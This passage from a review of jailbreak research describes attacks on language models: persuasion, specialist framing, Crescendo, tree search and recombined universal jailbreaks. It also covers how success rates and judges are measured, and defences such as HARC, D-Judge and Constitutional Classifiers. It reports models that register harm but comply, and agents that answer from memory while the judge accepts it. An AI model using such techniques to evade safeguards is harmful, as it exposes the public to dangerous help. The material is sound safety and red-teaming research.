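Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Their best guess, which is plausible, is that models learn from human text how people respond to experts, friends and earlier commitments, and that training on human feedback then rewards agreeable behaviour. They also infer that the weakness lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because reasoning didn't remove it. But their two studies used different models and requests, so the results can't show how much reasoning helped. A direct test would be to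 run the same model on the same prompts with its reasoning on and off.

The term "social pressure" describes the user's behaviour without explaining its effect inside the model. Persuasion might weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, strengthen its tendency to comply, or lead it to assume the request has a harmless purpose. The experiments are consistent with all three explanations.

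### Requests in a specialist context

Specialists need to discuss dangerous subjects, and a model that always refused to discuss them would be useless to those specialists. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have learned to treat signs of expertise as signs of a legitimate purpose. Attacks that exploited this succeeded on 93% to 100% of harmful requests across seven leading models, according to the paper's judge model.

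To find out why, Hung and colleagues recorded the internal states of a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, and plotted them in two dimensions. The opening messages of an attack were among the harmless requests. The messages that sought harmful content were between the harmless and harmful groups, on the harmless side of the boundary. They conclude that the model is uncertain in this area and refuses unreliably.

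They also measured the model's attention to the sensitive words in 20 harmful requests. Attention was high when the request came alone and stayed high when the same request followed a specialist discussion. It fell only when the researchers worked the request into the discussion. Distraction by a long context therefore doesn't explain the effect by itself.

The rest of the explanation is less certain. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in a hidden state, so points that look close may be far apart in the full space. In this plot, the attacks that got the most harmful answers were also nearest the refusal region. If the attacks worked by making requests seem harmless, one might expect the opposite. A simpler explanation is that requests for more harmful content look more harmful to the model and get more harmful answers when they succeed. The researchers didn't move a request's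 internal state and check whether the refusal rate changed, so its position on the plot may not be what causes the model to refuse or answer.

The high success rates also come mostly from much larger models than the one Hung and colleagues examined, and they partly reflect repeated attempts. With only one wording per attempt, the rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 93% to 54%. Hung and colleagues also note that their scoring process takes statements out of context, which may make some answers seem more harmful than they were.

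Even if the plot is right, an intermediate position doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed anything. The subject is dangerous and the context does make a legitimate purpose more likely, so a state between the two groups may reflect the evidence fairly. The mistake would then be giving the dangerous detail anyway. A model can discuss the subject with a real specialist and still withhold that detail, as OpenAI tries to train GPT-5 to do.

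### Which explanation fits which attack

These cases can be sorted into the four outcomes from *Safety for Whom?*, but the studies used different kinds of evidence, and only some of the classifications are well supported.

| Case | Likely outcome | Explanation that fits best | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the start of a reply | Understood but answered | The reply continues as it began, whatever the harm signal | Tests on leading closed models |
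| Crescendo | Neither understood nor refused | Earlier turns make the final reply register as more harmless | A probe trained on conversations, and a test of cause |
| Plain requests to reasoning models without further safety training | Understood at first, then answered | General compliance, helped by an assumed harmless purpose | The cause of unsafe answers that contain no excuse |
| Persuasion | Unknown | Social patterns learned from human text | Any measure of harm recognition |
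| Specialist context | Partly understood, then answered | The context makes a legitimate purpose seem likely | A test of cause, on more than one small model |

When an attacker splits a harmful task between two companies' models, each model may receive nothing it could recognise as harmful, so there is no need to explain why it ignored the harm. When a harmful request uses an encoding that the model can read but its safety training never covered, the model may answer with or without recognising the harm, depending on whether the harm signal survives the encoding.

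The self-harm conversations resemble the reasoning failures because a harmless purpose replaced a harmful one that the user had stated openly. The chatbots' first refusals suggest that they recognised the danger, but it is unknown whether they still recognised it when they answered.

Many real attacks will fit more than one row. The attacking models in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment used persuasion over ten turns, so a target could have yielded to social cues, lost the harm signal as the conversation grew, or both. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to probe the request and the reply, read the reasoning, and ask the model about harm during the same attack. Yong and Bach came closest, collecting all four kinds of evidence from one model, but they studied requests that involved no attack.

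## Measuring whether an attack worked and how dangerous the answer is

Researchers usually report a single success rate for an attack, but that rate depends heavily on how they run the test. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, most of one attack's successes on GPT-5 no longer counted under stricter judging. Anyone who wants to know how well current models resist attacks therefore has to check what each study counted as a success.

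### Why rates from different papers don't compare

Suppose three testers try to get the bookshop's assistant to give away the ending of a detective novel. One counts every reply that isn't a refusal, including a vague remark about the mood of the last chapter. Another counts only replies that name a murderer. The third checks the name against the book and finds that the assistant sometimes made one up. They could report very different success rates from the same conversations.

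The choice of requests matters too. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) attacked six models with seven goals, which included help with biological weapons, explicit sexual content, and investment advice that someone might use to manipulate a market. The attack would have the same 86% success rate against a model that refused only the weapons request as against one that refused only the investment request, although the second model would be far more dangerous.

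Testers also differ in how many tries they allow and in whether they attack a model alone or the product with its classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test on the model without its production safeguards, so the result understates how hard the product is to jailbreak.

Shen and colleagues don't claim that their attack beats earlier ones, because the published success rates for those attacks were measured with different judges, definitions of success and model versions. A fair comparison requires running both attacks on the same models with the same judge, as Zhang and colleagues did.

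### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack works 5% of the time, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Two papers could correctly report 5% and 64% for the same attack on the same model if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success within 20 attempts.

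Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some requests are harder than others. An average of 5% could mean that every request has a 5% chance each time. It could also mean that the model always answers one request in 20 and never answers the rest, in which case trying again achieves nothing. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success in these two cases and in one between them:

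| Attempts per request | Every request has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half have none | 5% always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 20.5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 43.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50.0% | 5% |

With one attempt per request, all three cases look identical, so a single-attempt rate can't show how much a persistent attacker would gain.

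There is some evidence that requests do vary in how hard they are to jailbreak. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Claude models. One of the attacks was a tree search, in which an attacking model writes several prompts, keeps the most promising and refines them for up to three steps. If every request were equally hard and the steps were independent, each step would produce about a third of the successes. But about half came at the first step against both Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, apparently because the easiest requests succeeded immediately and only harder ones remained for the later steps.

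Attempts can depend on one another in other ways. An attacker who reads each refusal can improve the next prompt, which makes later attempts more likely to work. A developer who suspends an account after several refusals ends the series early.

Repetition also magnifies the judge's mistakes. OpenAI scores GPT-5.6 by its worst result across a set of multi-turn attacks, and notes that with a large attack budget both the model and the judge have to get every case right. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies would have about a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 100 such replies, and the model would appear to have failed. For this reason, OpenAI expects its results to vary more at large budgets and calls them directional. On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, did about as well as GPT-5.5.

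### When the answer has to be usable

Shen and colleagues wanted to separate answers someone could act on from those that were only partly harmful, so they had three judge models from different families debate each final reply and vote on a checklist. Three items were critical: whether the answer was complete, contained real values instead of placeholders, and gave details specific enough to follow. A reply that passed any one of these scored as a success, but it had to pass all three to count as a full success.

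The researchers did three runs of 42 attacks each, testing six models on seven goals. Judged by score, 41 or 42 of the attacks succeeded in each run (97.6% to 100%). The number of full successes was 28, 29 and 33 (66.7% to 78.6%). So in 19% to 33% of the attacks, the model's answer passed the looser test based on score but wasn't complete enough to use.

The stricter test also changes which models look safest. In the third run, the attack succeeded by score on all seven goals against Grok 4 and on six against GPT-5.2, but each model gave full answers to only four. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large gave full answers to all seven. With only seven goals, one reply changes a model's rate by 14 percentage points, so this is weak evidence for ranking the models.

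Even the stricter rate may be too high. In a small trial on 34 human-labelled replies, the judges missed only one of the 20 harmful ones but wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. The attacking model also received the judges' scores during the conversation, so it could steer towards replies that scored highly. Shen and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for an attacker who sees only the target's replies. They also attacked the models without any added moderation.

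The paper on StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, had already raised the problem of "empty jailbreaks", in which a model stops refusing but says nothing useful. StrongREJECT includes specificity in a continuous score. Shen and colleagues argue that this doesn't establish whether an answer is complete enough to act on, so they designed their checklist to assess completeness.

A specific answer can also be wrong. A judge model may detect quantities and steps in a reply without being able to check whether they would work. The attack may also make the attacked model less accurate, for instance by forcing it to write in an unusual format. Researchers have called this loss the "jailbreak tax" since 2025.

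To measure it, a tester needs questions with known answers. The bookshop could ask a jailbroken assistant for the endings of 100 novels, ask a version with no rule about endings for the same ones, and compare how many each gets right. If the jailbroken version got 40 right and the other 90, a high attack success rate would be much less worrying. Even a correct answer may provide little uplift, meaning help beyond what a search engine already offers.

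### Five judges and three Claude models

Franco's study shows how much the results depend on the judges, even when they all rate the same replies. He used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed them. A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least four of the five rated it harmful.

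Across 6,840 flagged replies, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20% harmful. The other three judges rated 58% to 66% harmful. An earlier panel had three judges, but one confirmed 99% to 100% of what it received, so the panel offered little more protection than a single judge.

Franco kept every verdict, so he could calculate the success rates under each possible rule. These figures combine the tree search with one-shot persuasion, the two attacks that he ran in full on all three models:

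| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 ranks safest under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 under the two loosest rules but much better under the strictest, where its rate falls to about an eighth of the highest figure. Fable 5.1 therefore ranks as the least robust of the three only when at least three judges must agree.

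The panel reviewed only replies that the scoring model had flagged, so it couldn't recover any harmful replies that model had missed. Franco also read a random sample of the replies from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the user had asked for. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases would have marked many of these as safe, and it would also have counted a harmless evasion as a successful attack.

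The models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 returned some text for 91% of the attacks, Fable 5 for only 56.1% and Fable 5.1 for 76.4%. Among the attacks that got a reply, the tree search succeeded 10.13% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.74% against Fable 5 and 12.07% against Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage under this attack therefore came from not replying. Counting only attacks that got a reply hardly changed the results for persuasion, which succeeded 3.07% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.69% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1.

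Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion. That is a fair explanation of why the rates differ, but the overall rate is the better guide to safety because an empty reply gives no help to someone looking for dangerous information. Classifiers may also have caused some of the empty replies, although Franco says he didn't model all the safeguards in a finished product. A model that often returns nothing may frustrate people with harmless requests, which this test couldn't detect.

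The apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 should be treated with caution because Franco tested the newer model in a later round with a different attacking model. He says the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. He argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both attacks about equally, whereas persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, a far greater improvement than the tree search showed. But one-shot persuasion depends on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, so a better writer might help it more. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco hasn't done this.

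His laboratory, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, also develops HackAgent, the open-source tool that ran the attacks, so he has some interest in showing that it works. The panel of outside models and the published results under every rule make the study easier to trust, but nobody has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale.

Success rates vary widely by subject, which the overall rates don't show. On cybersecurity requests, the attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, they succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. A company choosing a model would learn more from the rate for the subject it is concerned about than from the average.

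Franco also tried encodings and other fixed templates on the two older models, and these almost never worked. They produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 in 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%, and 17 of Fable 5, or 0.04%. Each request was tried with six templates, so Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to at most about 1% of the requests. That is much lower than in 2023, when one text encoding got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 34% of the requests in a much smaller test.

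### Time to the first success

A success rate over ten tries doesn't show whether the model complied on the first or the tenth. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures this for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as software for posting online. Its testing system, STING, has one model plan an attack and another conduct it over several turns, while judge models check whether the agent has completed each part of the plan. STING tries up to ten plans for each harmful task, with up to ten turns per plan.

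The researchers call each plan a strategy and record *S*, the number of the first strategy that works. From this they calculate a discovery curve, the probability that an attacker has succeeded by strategy *s*:

D(*s*) = P(*S* ≤ *s*)

They then add up the values of the curve for all ten strategies to get a single score, which they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery:

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

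Suppose two agents both end up helping with 60% of the harmful tasks. One complies with all of these at the first strategy, so its curve is 0.6 throughout and its score is 6. The other refuses them all until the tenth strategy, so its score is only 0.6. Their ordinary success rates would be equal, although the second agent would take an attacker far more effort.

This method comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. If an agent hasn't given way when the test ends, the researchers record only that it held out that long, rather than treating it as permanently safe.

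They tested five models on 176 prompts from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents. AgentHarm scores what the agent did, for instance whether it used the right tools in the right order. These are the average scores out of 100, where higher means more help with the harmful task:

| Target model | Single prompt | Up to 5 strategies | Up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |
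| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable of the five models to a single prompt, but repeated attacks raised its score only slightly, while the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next roughly doubled. A single-prompt test would therefore have misranked the models' resistance to a persistent attacker. However, the researchers kept the best score from all the strategies, whereas the single prompt had only one try, so the gains reflect extra attempts as well as the conversations. The second five strategies added much less than the first five, which again suggests that attacks on the easier tasks succeed early.

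Talokar and colleagues also calculated a conventional success rate, the share of prompts for which the agent completed every part of a plan, which sometimes disagreed with the AgentHarm score. When the prompts named the tools to use, GPT-5.1's AgentHarm score rose from 31.4 to 36.7, but its success rate fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the fall may be due to chance. But the researchers found that some agents completed parts of a plan by writing an answer from memory instead of using the tools. The judge accepted this, although the agent had done less in the test environment. A record of an agent's actions is therefore a better measure of harm than a judge's opinion of its replies.

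The method also lets researchers compare conditions by their hazard, the chance that the next strategy works if all the earlier ones have failed. Compared with English, the hazard for Gemini 3 Flash was higher in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while for Qwen3-Next it was lower in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Urdu and Telugu were not consistently easier to attack, although they should have been if refusals simply failed to carry over to languages that safety training rarely covers, as mismatched generalization might suggest. However, Qwen3-Next's trouble with tools in other languages may have hidden some of this effect.

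### Comparisons across many models

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the method behind the consortium's finding that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack. Testers first run an ordinary safety test and then repeat it under attack with the same criteria. The result is what MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap:

gap = safe replies without an attack − safe replies under attack

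If a model gives safe replies to 95% of requests normally and to 80% under attack, its gap is 15 percentage points. Because the same evaluators score both conditions, an evaluator that is always too strict or too lenient should distort the gap less than it distorts either rate. But a model with a small gap can still be unsafe. A model that goes from 60% to 55% has a gap of only five points, yet it gives far fewer safe replies in both conditions than one that goes from 95% to 80%.

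MLCommons doesn't name the 39 models in its summary, so the result supports a general claim that attacks still work to some degree but can't help anyone choose between products. MLCommons also used widely known jailbreaks, which developers have had the best chance to train against.

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* names its models, including some very recent ones. Claude Sonnet 5 is first with a score of 98, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 with 94.61 and Grok 4.7 High with 93.31. F5 sells security products, and its scores aren't attack success rates, so they aren't comparable with Franco's figures.

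### Searching for a universal jailbreak

An attacker who plans to ask many questions would rather find one technique that works on most of them than a separate technique for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI launched the leaderboard in July 2026 to estimate what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak.

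FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into their building blocks and had software recombine them. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an expert had guided. FAR.AI ran these against four models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The table gives the number that were universal in at least one domain:

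| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone cost $24. Expert guidance made attacks on the weaker models much more successful. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. The cost figures therefore apply to an attacker with little skill, and someone who knew which techniques to combine would probably pay much less.

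The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. In simplified form, the reasoning is that 1,000 random attacks were tried and all failed. If 0.3% of all random attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be about 5%. The true share is therefore probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would need to try more than 300 combinations on average to find one that worked. FAR.AI's calculation also corrects for attacks that largely duplicate each other, since 1,000 near-copies would provide much less evidence than 1,000 different attacks.

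This is strong evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist recombined public techniques much better than the other two models do, and their classifiers probably account for a good part of the difference. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of attack. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says that FAR.AI deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it measured whether the safeguards failed but not how useful the answers would have been to an attacker.

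The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more success against GPT-5.6. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI's system card reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, and developed some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to look for security flaws and ways to exploit them. AISI's blog lists no post on these tests, so this account comes from OpenAI by way of Penligent, which writes about security.

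FAR.AI's and AISI's results on GPT-5.6 are compatible because the two groups tested differently. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and ran the same ones on every model. AISI's testers worked on one developer's safeguards at a time, and testers who can study a refusal and adjust may find an attack that recombining public techniques would not. FAR.AI's lower bound applies only to its own kind of search, so it doesn't conflict with a success that took an expert a few hours.

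AISI and FAR.AI may also have tested different versions. AISI did its testing before the launch, and OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks that AISI reported. If FAR.AI tested the released model, it would have faced safeguards that OpenAI had already repaired. AISI's findings therefore don't show that the same jailbreaks still work. They suggest that a capable team could find others, since each new round of testing produced more.

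The two organisations also use the word "universal" differently. FAR.AI counts the share of separate requests that an attack gets the model to answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model. An attack could get answers to 80% of single questions but fail halfway through a long task, or work reliably on one kind of long task but fail on most of FAR.AI's questions.

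Penligent also reports that AISI's jailbreaks appeared to preserve GPT-5.6's performance on public tests of hacking skill. The jailbreak tax seems to have been small in this case, so jailbreaking may not always make a model less capable.

Automated searches may also become more effective than FAR.AI's. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also run such searches. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. AISI still found some within hours, which suggests that a large automated search can't yet replace skilled human testers.

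Robustness can also be measured by how long experts take to jailbreak a model. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, though every system they tested remained vulnerable. For GPT-5.5, the testers needed six hours to develop one that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

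These times depend on the testers' skill, their experience with earlier models and how much access the developer gives them, so an ordinary attacker might need far longer. Needing a few hours of expert work is a real obstacle for someone acting alone but a much smaller one for a well-funded group.

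## Defences that read the whole conversation or the model's own signals

Jailbreaks succeed for different reasons, so a defence that repairs one weakness may do nothing for another. If a model detects harm but answers anyway, its developer can increase the harm signal's influence on the response. That won't help if the signal fades over a long conversation, in which case a separate mechanism has to track the risk. Some requests remain ambiguous even after careful reading, and for those the model needs a better option than full compliance or refusal. All of these repairs have drawbacks, usually more computation, slower responses or refusals of harmless requests.

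### Using the harm signal that is already there

Zhao and colleagues proposed a filter, Latent Guard, that averages their harm score over the layers at the last token of the request. It blocks the request if the average is positive, whether or not the model is about to refuse. Setting it up took only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The filter uses hidden states that the model already computes as it reads, so it adds almost no computation and can block a request before the reply begins.

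They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta trained specifically to sort safe requests from unsafe ones. Each cell below gives the share of cases that Llama Guard 3 classified correctly, followed by the share for Latent Guard. The test cases differ between columns because each column uses the ones that its own model got wrong.

| Test cases | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
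|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks using machine-generated suffixes | 100% / 100% | 99.2% / 91% | 97.8% / 100% |
| Jailbreaks using persuasive rewording | 0% / 41.6% | 6.8% / 65% | 17.8% / 75% |
| Jailbreaks using prompt templates | 76% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 91.4% / 53.5% |
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 45.5% / 93.9% | 37.3% / 59.3% | 59.4% / 54.6% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 84.4% / 100% | 50% / 78.5% | 50% / 91.6% |

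Latent Guard did better in most comparisons, and its advantage on needlessly refused requests is useful because most filters increase needless refusals. But it missed between a quarter and three fifths of the persuasive jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes made the harm score negative, meaning the model internally represented the request as harmless and the filter had nothing to detect. The Wharton persuasion experiments used different prompts and newer models, so this finding may not explain their results.

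The filter did much worse on requests unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, a set of messages from real users, the Qwen2 version caught 34% of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged about 20% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% and wrongly flagged 7.4%. On a moderation test set from OpenAI, the same version of Latent Guard caught 21.5% of the sexual content, but this rose to 94.1% after the researchers added about 50 examples of that category. A developer can therefore repair a gap with few examples, but only after finding it. The tests included no multi-turn attacks. After a Crescendo conversation, the last message might give the filter very little to detect.

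HARC, the defence from Chua and colleagues, changes the model itself. Its extra training makes the harm and refusal signals rise together, so that a model which registers harm should also refuse. For each training request, the researchers measure how closely the hidden states align with the harmfulness direction (*p*ₕ) and the refusal direction (*p*ᵣ). A harmful request incurs this penalty:

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − *p*ₕ) + max(0, 0.5 − *p*ᵣ)

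Suppose a jailbroken request has a harm value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1. The penalty's harm term is zero and its refusal term is 0.4, so training reduces the penalty by strengthening refusal. For a harmless request, any positive value of either signal adds to the penalty. Two other terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

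Chua and colleagues apply the same penalty to the first 32 tokens of the reply. They had found that under some attacks the harm signal was weak at the end of the request but returned while the model was writing the harmful answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Crescendo conversations, where the signal faded in the reply. HARC may therefore have a weaker signal to use against Crescendo, which Chua and colleagues didn't test.

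The table compares HARC with other ways of retraining the same two models. Circuit Breakers is the method behind the RR defence that Scale AI's testers attacked. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The harm score is an average over four kinds of attack, and the refusal rate is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model refuses.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: harm score | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen2.5 7B: harm score | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless requests refused |
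|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Examples of refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.260 | 5.7% |

RepBend has the lowest harm score on Qwen2.5 because that model refused everything, so a defence's success rate means little unless we also know how often the model refuses. HARC has the best balance between low harm and few refusals. The paper calls the harm scores attack success rates, but its appendix defines them as the judge's average grade, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful and the rest harmless, or that every reply got a grade of 2.

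Linking the signals accounts for only part of HARC's benefit. On three of the attacks, the same training without the link reduced Llama's score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the link reduced it further to 0.120. Linking the signals in only the request or only the reply worked about as well against attacks as linking them in both. Doing both mainly reduced needless refusals.

HARC has less effect when the model detects no harm. A request disguised as a programming task produced almost no harm signal in either model, and HARC lowered Llama's score on such requests only from 0.350 to 0.290. HARC may also cause more needless refusals in larger models. Chua and colleagues describe the rate in these models as close to the original, but in one of their two tests, it rose from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. They didn't test attackers who know how HARC works. They found that anyone able to retrain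 the model can undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples, so it suits models that a company hosts better than models that people can download.

### Judging the conversation as a whole

The bookshop's assistant gave away the ending one suspect at a time because the shop checked each question separately. A better check would count how many suspects the customer has already ruled out. Conversation monitors work roughly this way. Temporal Context Awareness (TCA) adds up risk across turns. The Neural Barrier Function (NBF) models a conversation as a series of states and tries to stop the conversation before it reaches an unsafe state.

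Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, tested the two monitors, along with filters that check each message or reply by itself, against five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Defence | How it works | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.3% |
| TCA | Adds up risk over the conversation | 54.2% |
| NBF | Models the conversation as a series of states | 50.2% |
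| Llama Guard 3 | Checks each message or reply alone | 48.1% |
| WildGuard | Checks each message or reply alone | 46.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Checks each message or reply alone | 40.4% |
| D-Judge | Rewrites the replies | 8.6% |

The two monitors did worse than all three filters that ignore the history. Access to the whole conversation evidently isn't enough if the system reading it is poor at recognising harm. However, Gong and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own defence, and they ran the two monitors with the monitors' original settings, which may not have suited these attacks. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these two monitors than against monitoring whole conversations in general.

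Their own defence, D-Judge, corrupts the feedback that guides an attack. An automated multi-turn attack usually relies on a judge model to score each reply, and the attacking model uses these scores to track its progress. D-Judge rewrites the target's replies so that they keep their meaning but score as more harmful. The attacking model then builds on replies that brought it no closer to the goal, or stops because the judge has scored a failed attempt as a success.

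The rewriter is a small model with 4 billion weights. To train it, the researchers collected pairs of replies that meant the same thing but that Llama Guard rated differently for safety. They first trained the rewriter to turn the safer-looking reply in each pair into the other, then to choose the most alarming of several equivalent versions. A separate model checks whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

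Gong and colleagues scored each attack on the target's original reply, before any rewriting, so that D-Judge would not distort its own results. Crescendo's success rate fell from 81.8% to 12% and X-Teaming's from 73% to 17%. Part of the drop came from attacks that stopped too early. When the researchers made X-Teaming continue after a top score, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. With one scoring prompt, D-Judge cut X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when the attacker used GPT-4o as its judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when it used GPT-5.4. The average of 8.6% therefore probably overstates the protection against attackers with newer models.

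It also shows little about human attackers, who read the replies themselves and were the most successful in Scale AI's tests. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge can disrupt only attacks that learn from the defended model's replies.

The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in an ordinary conversation, so a 500-token reply would take about four seconds longer. GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, while its score on a test of following exact instructions hardly changed. Ordinary users also receive replies that the rewriter has made to sound more harmful. In a conversation about self-harm, alarming wording could itself do damage, which neither benchmark measures.

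### Giving the safe part of an answer

Even a perfect record of the conversation may not show the user's purpose. OpenAI's safe completions, the training method that rewards GPT-5 for helpfulness multiplied by safety, reduce the need to guess that purpose. If a customer asks the bookshop's assistant about the last chapter, it can discuss the setting, the style and whether readers liked it. It leaves out the murderer's name in any case, so it doesn't need to know whether the customer has finished the book.

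This makes a false explanation much less useful. If a model must either answer in full or refuse, a convincing reason can get the user a full answer, but claiming to be a nurse or a security tester gains very little when the model gives everyone the same general information and withholds the same details. This fits the results from Yuan and colleagues, whose method improved safety mainly where the user's purpose was unclear.

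Professionals who need the details can't get them unless the developer offers verified access. The method also requires finer judgement than refusal, because the model has to recognise when general information becomes dangerous detail. If it judges each reply separately, several acceptable answers may add up to one it should have withheld. The model, or a classifier beside it, therefore needs to apply the limit to everything the model has said so far.

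### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers using a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts help with obtaining controlled chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model without refusal training write requests and replies of both kinds. They translated and reworded these, added known styles of jailbreak, and trained the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, a developer can rewrite the list and generate new examples.

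One classifier reads the user's input. Another estimates at every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. This lets the user read the answer as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system, because the software around a working classifier can still fail.

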